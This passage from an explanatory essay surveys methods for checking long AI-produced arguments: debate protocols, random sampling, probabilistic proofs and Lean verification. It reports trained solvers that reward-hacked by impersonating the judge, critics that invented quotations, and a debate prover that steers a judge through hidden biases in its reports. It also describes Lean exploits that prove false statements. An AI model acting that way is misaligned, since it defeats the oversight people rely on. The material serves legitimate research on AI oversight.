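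But an honest prover can lose in the same way. Suppose the prover has a correct chain of 1,000 steps and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9 per cent. Those probabilities imply one false step on average, which would be enough to defeat the claim. The true probability of each step is 100 per cent, but the prover can't demonstrate a difference as small as 0.1 percentage points. The guarantee for honest provers therefore applies only to *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims can't overturn the conclusion. The procedure rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones, because it has no way to separate the correct from the incorrect, so it remains sound but is not complete.

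The prover needs only one stable way of splitting the claim, and sometimes can find one by adding evidence. For example, a programmer can supply many overlapping tests so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. But for some claims, the prover can't find a stable way in reasonable time.

The proof is also an example of the problem it addresses, because an earlier version had an error in its main theorem. The error came from defining stability with the probability of each sub-claim given the others. The corrected version uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now among the paper's authors.

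### How much can one false sub-claim change?

Those three and Jonah Brown-Cohen later designed a simpler procedure. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the prover splits a claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. If the opponent objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, the prover loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that one.

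Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and the prover lists two-thirds of them as doing so. If the assumption is unjustified, no more than half can support it, so the prover must have falsely listed at least one-sixth of all the papers. A random pick from the list exposes a lie with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1/4. But if the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false case would reverse the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure, so the prover loses for relying on such a close count.

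*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, makes this precise for other ways of combining sub-claims. The opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with odds that favour the ones that matter most. The best odds guarantee some chance of picking a false sub-claim, however well the prover hides the false ones, and ρ is one divided by that chance. It is 4 when two-thirds of the papers support the assumption, and 1,000 for a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right. The opponent can calculate the odds from the structure of the argument, without knowing which sub-claims are true.

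If the debate goes down d levels, the opponent has to pick a false sub-claim at every level. One debate then exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the debaters have to repeat it on the order of ρᵈ times. The table applies this to several arguments, assuming every level has the same structure.

| What the prover says | False sub-claims needed to overturn it | Chance that one random pick exposes a lie | Average number of debates needed with three levels, at most |
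|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 99 papers support the claim | 31 of the 80 | 39% | 17 |
| 66 of 99 do | 17 of the 66 | 26% | 59 |
| 60 of 99 do | 11 of the 60 | 18% | 162 |
| 50 of 99 do | 1 of the 50 | 2% | 125,000 |
| All of 1,000 steps are right | 1 of the 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 billion |

Debate can save a lot of work when the evidence has some slack. With ρ = 4 and five levels, about 3,070 debates are enough to expose a lie with 95 per cent probability, even if each claim splits into 99 and the tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. For a chain, checking this way takes about as much work as reading everything.

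Li and colleagues prove that no other procedure of this kind can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If the bottom-level questions are all different, a checker that errs at most 5 per cent of the time needs at least 0.9ρᵈ judgements, even if it can see the whole tree and has an honest opponent's help. For the 1,000-step chain, that is at least 900 judgements. This count includes checks that the opponent makes by predicting what a person would say, so the result is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where a person reads only one step but the opponent has already gone through all of them.

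Their procedure also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds for each individual claim, rather than only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, which probably makes training harder.

To get below ρᵈ, researchers would have to look inside the black box. Classical proof systems do this with computer programs, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do it with human judgement, because that would mean something like reading the code that produces the judgement. Other proposals need no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi (2026), uses a single prover for arguments that still hold when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong.

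*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) calls honesty in at least one debater a strong assumption. In its alternative, people digitally sign each judgement, and the prover shows that the signed judgements support the claim. This removes the need for an honest opponent and saves time for the person who makes the final decision, but somebody still has to judge and sign all 1,000 steps.

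### Experiments with human and machine judges

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The programs revealed one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four pixels, and from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six. But the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, and few disputes in prose rest on evidence so easy to verify.

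Later experiments had mixed results, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Another team led by Zachary Kenton found that year that debate helped less consistently when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judging an argument too long to read is closer to the situation Khan's team studied, since the debaters have read the argument and the judge hasn't.

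Kenton and colleagues then studied using a debate's verdict as the reward in training. They were concerned about *reward hacking*, in which an AI system learns to exploit mistakes in how its trainers score it. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In debate training, the model being trained also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

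Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to insert these comments, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

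Debate raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent when the researchers scored answers against a key. More usefully, accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when to stop training before accuracy falls. Some of the difference may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The researchers don't fully understand why debate helped.

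In early trials, the critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe long answers. The researchers had to limit objections to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, the critics learned to quibble about the wording of problems as well as point out real gaps. Telling them to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because the reward for winning outweighed the instruction.

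When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the critics invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. This is some evidence that further exchanges can make up for a weak judge, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations.

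Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic directly for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. This is a serious problem for debate, because a critic that can find the mistake doesn't help much if it can't convince the judge. Another limitation is that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A bad argument can lead to a true conclusion, so the judge might still have to solve the problem after a critic had found a false step. Judging only the disputed step would be easier and closer to the original idea.

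Kenton and colleagues report that other experiments in 2026 were less encouraging. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics and found that solvers became more accurate, but that critics increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Their model could already solve most of the problems before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why the team weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of this shows how debate would work on questions without a definite answer, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

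### True evidence that misleads

A debate can end with the right verdict and still leave the judge with a false belief about something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the prover wins by saying so. But the prover also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody has asked about. From the many true pieces of evidence that the bridge is unsafe, the prover chooses the ones that hint at poor maintenance, so the opponent has no false statement to point to.

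Barnes and Christiano had encountered a related trick, in which a debater makes only true claims that together suggest a false answer. They countered it by letting the opponent challenge the inference and argue about which answer the claims support. That works when the false impression affects the verdict, but here the verdict is correct.

Holland and colleagues analyse the problem in the version of doubly-efficient debate where the prover reports a probability for each step. The prover conveys a hidden message by shifting every report slightly up or down. If the shift is smaller than 1/(16d), with d as in the judge's sampling test, the prover's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information the shifts reveal grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, until it levels off. A long argument therefore gives the prover more room to influence the judge without breaking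 any rule.

One proposal is to let the opponent object to a whole series of reports as well as to a single one. Random errors tend to cancel out over many reports, but a consistent shift in one direction does not, so 100 reports together can reveal a shift about ten times smaller than one report can. With suitable settings, a prover who reports without bias wins a true case at least 60 per cent of the time, while one who uses a detectable shift wins less than 1 per cent of the time. Settling such an objection takes the judge more work, because the whole series must be checked. The method also needs numbers to average, so it would not catch the prover in the bridge debate, who only chose which true things to mention.

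## Checking a few steps chosen at random

Dividing the reading takes many people, and debate needs an opponent who looks honestly for the flaw. Someone with neither can read a few steps chosen at random, as auditors do with invoices. Suppose they read 20 of the 1,000 steps and judge each one correctly. If a single step is false, the sample has a 2 per cent chance of including it. If a quarter of the steps are false, the chance of finding at least one is over 99 per cent.

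| False steps among the 1,000 | Chance of finding one in 20 steps | In 100 steps | In 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 250 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Sampling measures the general quality of an argument but usually misses a single fatal error. If 20 randomly chosen steps are all correct, that is good evidence that fewer than about 14 per cent of the steps are false. This is useful for judging the references in a long report, but a long proof could still contain more than 100 false steps. Sampling works better when errors share a cause and so cluster. A dishonest prover can easily hide a single false step if the checker picks which steps to check before the text is final.

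The results are worse when readers make mistakes. The readers described earlier miss 20 per cent of false steps and object to 2 per cent of sound ones. If they read 20 random steps, they object to something in 33 per cent of correct arguments and in 34 per cent of arguments with one false step, so the spot check is almost useless for distinguishing the two.

### Making one error show up in many places

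Some claims have a structure that lets a random test catch even a single error. The standard example, which Zhang and colleagues also use, is Rusins Freivalds's 1977 test for checking the product of two matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a prover claims that it is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

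The checker makes a short random list t by tossing a coin to choose a 0 or a 1 for each column of C. The checker then multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final result with C times t. If C is correct, the two always agree.

| Random list t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
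| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The test finds an error at least half the time, for matrices of any size. Suppose C has a wrong entry in some column, and the checker tosses the coin for that column last. Changing that toss from 0 to 1 shifts the two sides of the comparison by different amounts, so they can agree for at most one of the two outcomes.

Freivalds' test takes much less work than redoing the multiplication when the matrices are big. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Checking one random entry of the product would find a single wrong entry one time in a million. One round of Freivalds' test takes at most three million multiplications and finds the error at least half the time, so 20 rounds miss it less than once in a million.

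*Interactive proofs* use random questions in a similar way. Suppose someone claims that two brands of water taste different, but the checker can't taste any difference. The checker tosses a coin to choose a brand, pours it where the claimant can't see, and asks which it is. They repeat this 20 times. If the waters are identical, the claimant can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of getting every answer right. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the checker that the waters differ, even though the checker still can't taste the difference.

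In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true claim in PSPACE, the same class that debate can reach. The prover turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, which are formulas such as x² + 3x. In each round, the checker picks a random number and the prover has to give the polynomial's value there. A prover who started with a false statement almost always has to make another false one to stay consistent, until the statement is about a value that the checker can calculate alone. In principle, a prover could use this method to show that all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings in the Pythagorean triples problem fail, without a 200-terabyte record. But an honest prover would need to do about as much work as going through all the colourings, which is impossible.

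In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the prover rewrites the entire proof in a redundant form. The checker then reads a few random positions and doesn't need to question the prover. For example, the numbers 3 and 5 can be extended along a straight line to give 3, 5, 7, 9, 11. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, which differs in four of the five positions because two different lines can cross at most once.

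Curves do the same for longer lists. We can treat 1,000 numbers as the first points on a curve given by a polynomial of degree at most 999, then extend it to 10,007 positions, using only remainders after division by 10,007. Two different curves of this kind agree in at most 999 positions. So even if two lists differ in only one entry, their extended versions differ in at least 9,008 positions, and comparing them at one random position will reveal a difference at least nine times in ten.

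A prover could still write down something that isn't such a curve, or encode a list of steps that don't follow from one another. The checker has to test for both. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that it can do so by reading a fixed number of positions, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, the checker rejects at least half the time, whatever the prover has written, so 20 repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a million.

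This method comes very close to what a checker with little time wants, but the prover needs a complete formal proof before rewriting it. Ordinary software can usually read all of a formal proof, so the rewriting helps mainly when that would take too much computer time. Blockchains use practical descendants of these methods. The check also shows only that a valid proof exists, which is enough for an engineer who relies on the theorem but doesn't help a mathematician who wants to understand it.

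Philosophers disagree about whether a test like this can give knowledge. Don Fallis has argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs. Hamami replies in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* that anyone who accepts that such proofs give knowledge must also accept that people can know lottery propositions, such as that a particular ticket will lose. For someone deciding whether to rely on a claim, the error rate probably matters more than this dispute, and one in a million is much better than a careful human reading achieves.

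### Why this doesn't work directly for human judgement

The rewriting requires every step to be a known computation. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas also give answers for other numbers, such as x = 17, and the random tests depend on those answers. A person can judge whether step 612 is sound, but nobody could answer that question if it were written as a string of zeros and ones and some of them were replaced with 17s.

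Theorists call the black box that stands for a person's verdict an *oracle*. A result *relativises* if it holds for every oracle. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shamir's theorem doesn't relativise, but the corresponding theorem about debate does. This is one reason researchers turned to debate even though it needs an honest opponent.

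Researchers have also proved that no method can work for every oracle. Chiesa and Liu (2020) established several limits on probabilistic proofs about computations that consult oracles. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, considered an oracle that answers each new question at random and gives the same answer if asked again. They proved that no succinct argument, meaning one that takes much less work to check than the computation takes to run, can handle all computations that consult such an oracle. This holds even if the prover and checker can exchange messages, and even if the method only has to stop cheats with limited computing power.

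Chiesa and colleagues illustrate the hard case with a search for a drug. The claim is that some molecule passes every test on a list, and the test results are independent random bits. Knowing that a molecule passed 999 tests then doesn't help predict the result of the thousandth. Likewise, if the verdict on each step of the 1,000-step argument is unrelated to the others, a checker who has found 999 sound steps still has to check the last one.

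Chiesa and colleagues also prove that, in general, a prover can't convince a checker of such a claim while keeping the supporting data secret. In the drug example, a checker who wants to order a test has to submit the molecule's structure, which may be the trade secret. Neither giving the checker much more time nor adding an opponent solves this.

These theorems may be too pessimistic about people, whose verdicts are far from random. A reader who accepts a rule of inference in step 40 will probably accept it in step 400. The theorems don't rule out a method that uses such patterns, but its guarantee would depend on the patterns holding even when a prover chooses steps to break them.

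### One prover and a result with some slack

Sampling can work with human verdicts if the conclusion doesn't depend on every one of them. *How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Here the oracle is a person. The prover writes down every question it would ask the person, with its answer, and sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the prover from changing it later. The prover then gives an ordinary succinct proof that the listed answers lead to the claim, a step that involves only known computations. Finally, the checker picks random entries, has the prover reveal them, and asks a person those questions.

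If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list must be wrong. If ε is 5 per cent, 59 random questions expose a wrong answer at least 95 per cent of the time, whether the list has a thousand entries or a billion. The number of questions needed is proportional to 1/ε. A version without cryptography needs more questions when later ones depend on earlier answers. Li and colleagues note that this kind of robustness also limits a decomposition's sensitivity, which determines how many debates their procedure needs.

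*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with the 1,000-step chain. With one reader per step, a single wrong verdict out of 1,000 can hide the false step. With three readers per step, it takes two wrong verdicts out of 3,000, which is a smaller fraction. With 101 readers, it takes 51 out of 101,000, or about one in 2,000. Repeating questions lengthens the list faster than it raises the number of answers a cheat must falsify. To raise the fraction that must be falsified, the prover has to find separate lines of argument for the conclusion.

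Even without any slack, one question can be enough if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one curve that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The checker picks a random point on the question curve, asks the oracle about it, and compares the reply with the answer curve at the same point. If even one answer is wrong, the oracle's reply will differ from the answer curve at almost every point. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for a person. The protocol's designers hope it is a step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn to predict.

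Guan and colleagues reduce the work needed for the checks on robust results by saving and restoring the prover's state, which is possible with an AI but not with a human. The checker has the prover compute its long proof, asks about one position, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The restored prover has no record of the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them, just as if it had fixed the whole proof in advance. The method fails if the system can store information somewhere that the restoration doesn't reset.

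Restoring the state removes the need for a cryptographic fingerprint, so the guarantee no longer depends on unproven assumptions about which codes are hard to break. Guan and colleagues think this is prudent because AI systems have begun to attack such assumptions. Results still under review include a claimed faster method for solving the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on.

They tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a program that takes six pixels of an image and outputs whether they look like a particular digit. The full computation ran the oracle on up to 67 million random sets of pixels and took the majority answer. The checker needed a median of about 76 questions to the oracle, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. So few questions can give that assurance only if at least 30 per cent of the answers would have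 to be wrong to change the majority, so these votes were lopsided. The checker used less computing time than the full computation only once the full computation reached around seven million questions, and the prover took about 60 times as long as the full computation. The protocol could still be worthwhile if each question took an hour of a specialist's time, but the test involved no people.

### When the checker also makes mistakes

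In these protocols, a person's answer counts as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the person as a checker who can slip. Their model needs three figures for each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. The chance that the person does so is at least c, and the chance that an honest prover gives an adequate reply is at least a. A false claim then passes with probability at most

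1 − c(1 − q).

The checker keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. After each passed check, it divides the score by the probability that a false claim would pass that check, so a check that false claims often pass raises the score only slightly. The checker accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. It rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out.

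According to the soundness theorem, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does, including adapting to earlier questions. This holds because a false claim's score can't rise on average. If passing a check multiplies the score by 1.25, a false claim passes at most 80 per cent of the time, and failing sets the score to zero. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

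The completeness theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that an honest prover succeeds with a true claim. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, and a and c are the same for every check, that chance is at least (ac)ᴷ. Each extra check multiplies this bound by ac, so a review can be too long as well as too short. In one of the paper's examples, q is 0.2 and the person carries out the first check correctly 98.5 per cent of the time, then gets slightly worse with fatigue. The review must then have between 2 and 11 checks to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 10 per cent and the risk of rejecting a true one below 20 per cent.

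An organiser can use random checks to test an AI system's claim that its conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once, draws one at random, and compares it with the original records. If the keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the same speaker joins a panel at 10:15, the check fails when the organiser draws the requirement covering those two sessions, whatever the AI system says about them. With J requirements, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a schedule that has a conflict.

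A schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements. If the organiser gets each check right 90 per cent of the time and accepts a 5 per cent risk, the score reaches the threshold only after 332 passed checks. If only one question in five is random and the rest follow up on suspicions raised in the dialogue, the number rises to 1,663, because the follow-ups add no guaranteed evidence. Even with 332 checks and a perfect prover, a correct schedule is guaranteed only a 0.9³³² chance of passing, which is less than one in a quadrillion. An organiser who made no mistakes could settle the matter by checking each of the 100 requirements once. A single flaw is as hard to find by random sampling here as it was in the 1,000-step argument.

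Freivalds' test does much better because each round has an even chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two 20 × 20 matrices. They aim to accept a false product at most 5 per cent of the time and reject a true one at most 10 per cent of the time. In their model, a person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8 per cent of the time, so they could accept a false product up to 6.2 per cent of the time. Five rounds of Freivalds' test reduce this limit to 3.3 per cent and accept a true product at least 91.1 per cent of the time. Four rounds would accept too many false products, and six would reject too many true ones.

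But that comparison depends on a guess about how tiring the full multiplication is. With half the assumed mental load, redoing the multiplication also meets both targets, with limits of 3.4 per cent for each kind of error. The figures for a and c are also assumptions, and c is especially hard to justify. It has to hold for every reply a prover might give, including accurate ones laid out to confuse the reader, so an average success rate among volunteers isn't enough. For arguments in prose, q is also a problem, because few of them come with a complete list of requirements to draw from.

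In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, one language model defended an answer and another questioned it, with no human participants. The simulations don't test the theorems, because the models didn't use the prescribed checks or the evidence score. The results on 198 difficult science questions depended on the models. When Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Sonnet 4.6 and accepted its answer without any revision, the answer was right 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.1 per cent in the remaining cases. A pair of OpenAI models showed a similar gap, but the gap for a pair of Google models was small and could have been due to chance. When Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers, Haiku accepted 6 to 9 per cent of them.

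On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without revision and only 25 per cent of its right ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the same test, it accepted 37 per cent of the wrong answers and 73 per cent of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

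## Proofs checked by a machine

Software can check all 1,000 steps of an argument, so nobody has to sample them or find an honest opponent. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light or Rocq, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most arguments start as *natural-language proofs*, written in ordinary mathematical prose, and have to be translated into the formal language first. For a hard theorem this used to take experts years, but AI systems now do much of it. People who want to rely on the result still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

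### A short proof in Lean

This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k` | Definition: a whole number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. |
| `theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)` | The theorem is about any two whole numbers a and b. |
| `(ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b)` | Hypotheses: a is even and b is even. |
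| `: IsEven (a + b) := by` | Conclusion: a + b is even. The proof starts after "by". |
| `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` | Since a is even, take a k with a = 2k. |
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb` | Since b is even, take an m with b = 2m. |
| `exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩` | Then a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is even. |
| `#print axioms even_plus_even` | List every axiom that the proof relies on. |

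Lean expands the proof into a much longer record that contains every inference. Its *kernel*, the small core of the program, then accepts or rejects each inference by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether the prover found the proof by skill, by guesswork or with an AI model. If one step in the 1,000-step argument is false, the kernel rejects the whole proof. It also rejects correct arguments that skip a detail any mathematician could fill in, so a rejection often means only that the translation is unfinished.

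An axiom is a statement that a proof uses without proving it. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, names three harmless ones in *The Lean Language Reference*. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same, and the third lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Any other axiom needs a good explanation, because a single false one can make every statement provable. In *The Math Is Haunted*, on the blog overreacted, Dan Abramov adds a false axiom to Lean and uses it to prove both that 2 + 2 = 6 and that 2 + 2 ≠ 6.

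A prover can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom. Lean FRO warns that the editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even if an earlier result it depends on has such a gap. The gap does appear in the theorem's list of axioms.

### How much is left to read

A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, but still has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines, according to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits. At 50 lines a page and a page an hour, one person working full time would need 130 years to read it. The statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers,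 addition and powers.

The Riemann hypothesis also takes only a few lines to state in Lean, but one of them mentions the zeta function. The definition of that function depends on complex numbers and infinite sums, which have definitions of their own. The reader has to follow these definitions down to ones they already trust. Most of the definitions are in Mathlib, a large shared library of Lean mathematics, where many people have used them and would probably have noticed if they gave unexpected results.

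New definitions don't have this history, and reading them can take an expert. In May 2026 the AI company Logical Intelligence had its system translate an entire ChatGPT-generated paper into Lean, then asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at the translation. Buzzard recounts in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he and a colleague, Thomas Browning, inspected it and found that it proved what the company claimed.

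### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson finished a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the proof as a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After several years they were 99 per cent certain the proof was right, but couldn't certify it and had no energy left to continue. The proof did not appear in full until 2006.

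Hales decided to have a machine finish the job. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, and it took him and a team of more than 20 people until 2014. They describe the result in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015). The final statement is about spheres of radius 1 whose centres are at least 2 apart, so that they don't overlap. For every such packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of centres within distance r of a fixed point is at most

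πr³/√18 + cr².

When r is large, the second term hardly matters, and the formula implies that spheres can fill at most π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. A mathematician can check in a few minutes that this is what Kepler's conjecture means, whereas the referees had spent years checking the proof.

The main argument reduces the conjecture to three large computations. A computer can check that reduction in about five hours, but one of the computations, a long list of inequalities, took around 5,000 processor hours. The team used HOL Light for most of the work and Isabelle to enumerate graphs that represent possible arrangements of spheres. A sceptical reader therefore also has to check that the statement about these graphs means the same thing in both systems.

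Readers of a formal proof such as Flyspeck's don't have to check its steps themselves, but they still have to trust that its statement matches the intended claim and that its axioms are true. They also have to trust the kernel, and the compiler, operating system and processor that run it.

### True theorems that prove the wrong thing

A formal proof can be flawless but prove something other than what its name suggests. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In a discussion between Cīrulis, Weber and Velleman (2024), Daniel Weber defined "GoldbachConjecture" in Lean as 1 + 1 = 2 and then proved it in one line. This substitution is easy to spot, but a slightly wrong definition can be hard to notice. Weber advises proving many facts about a new definition, because a wrong one will probably lack some property it should have.

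Familiar symbols can mislead too. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for whole numbers of type `Nat`, because that type has no negative numbers. A mathematician who reads a formula with a minus sign may therefore agree to a different statement from the one Lean checks.

Hypotheses can also contradict each other. Lean accepts this theorem:

`theorem toy (n : Nat) (h₁ : 5 < n) (h₂ : n < 3) : n = n + 1 := by omega`

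It means that any whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 equals the number after it. This is true because no such numbers exist. The proof is "omega", a command for simple arithmetic that finds the contradiction, and the list of axioms shows nothing unusual. In a research paper, the contradiction might lie between five properties of a complicated function, and a specialist could take months to discover that no function has all five. The prover may also have written some of the hypotheses far above the theorem, where a hurried reader doesn't look.

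A checker can guard against this by asking the prover for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses and having Lean verify it. Nobody could supply one for the toy theorem. This test takes little work, though it doesn't show that the hypotheses cover all the cases people care about.

When a formal proof comes with a written one, readers also need to know whether it is a *faithful translation*, with the same claim and the same argument as the text. The kernel can't check this because its input is only the formal proof. For instance, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code didn't correspond to its paper.

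### Bugs in the compiler and the kernel

With help from GPT-5.6, Trail of Bits found its own short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Under Lean's logical definition, extracting one byte from a text at a very distant position gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Using both results, the firm could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. From that contradiction it could prove Fermat's theorem or any other statement, and the usual check marks still appeared.

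This bug was outside the kernel. Lean has a command, `native_decide`, that runs compiled code and accepts the answer without having the kernel check the calculation, so the proof depends on the compiler being right. That dependence shows up as an extra axiom in the list, and a reader who accepts only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the most dangerous part about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

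Bugs in the kernel are more serious, because the list of axioms doesn't reveal them. Two came to light in July 2026. The release notes for Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) report that Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That release fixed the bug on 22 July. An attacker could use it to prove anything, but only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, which already allowed cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect *comparator*, the tool Lean FRO recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Comparator takes a trusted file containing the statement, then checks that the submission proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms.

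Ramana Kumar found the second bug. On 25 July he published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep going, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this but have never proved it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a gap in how the kernel handled one complicated kind of definition. An unused part of the definition disappeared before the kernel checked it, so a nonsensical expression there could go unchecked.

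Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. This time the bug affected comparator, as the developers acknowledge in the notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The next release, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), came out on 10 August and fixed four more confirmed or possible soundness bugs, one of which also affected users of comparator.

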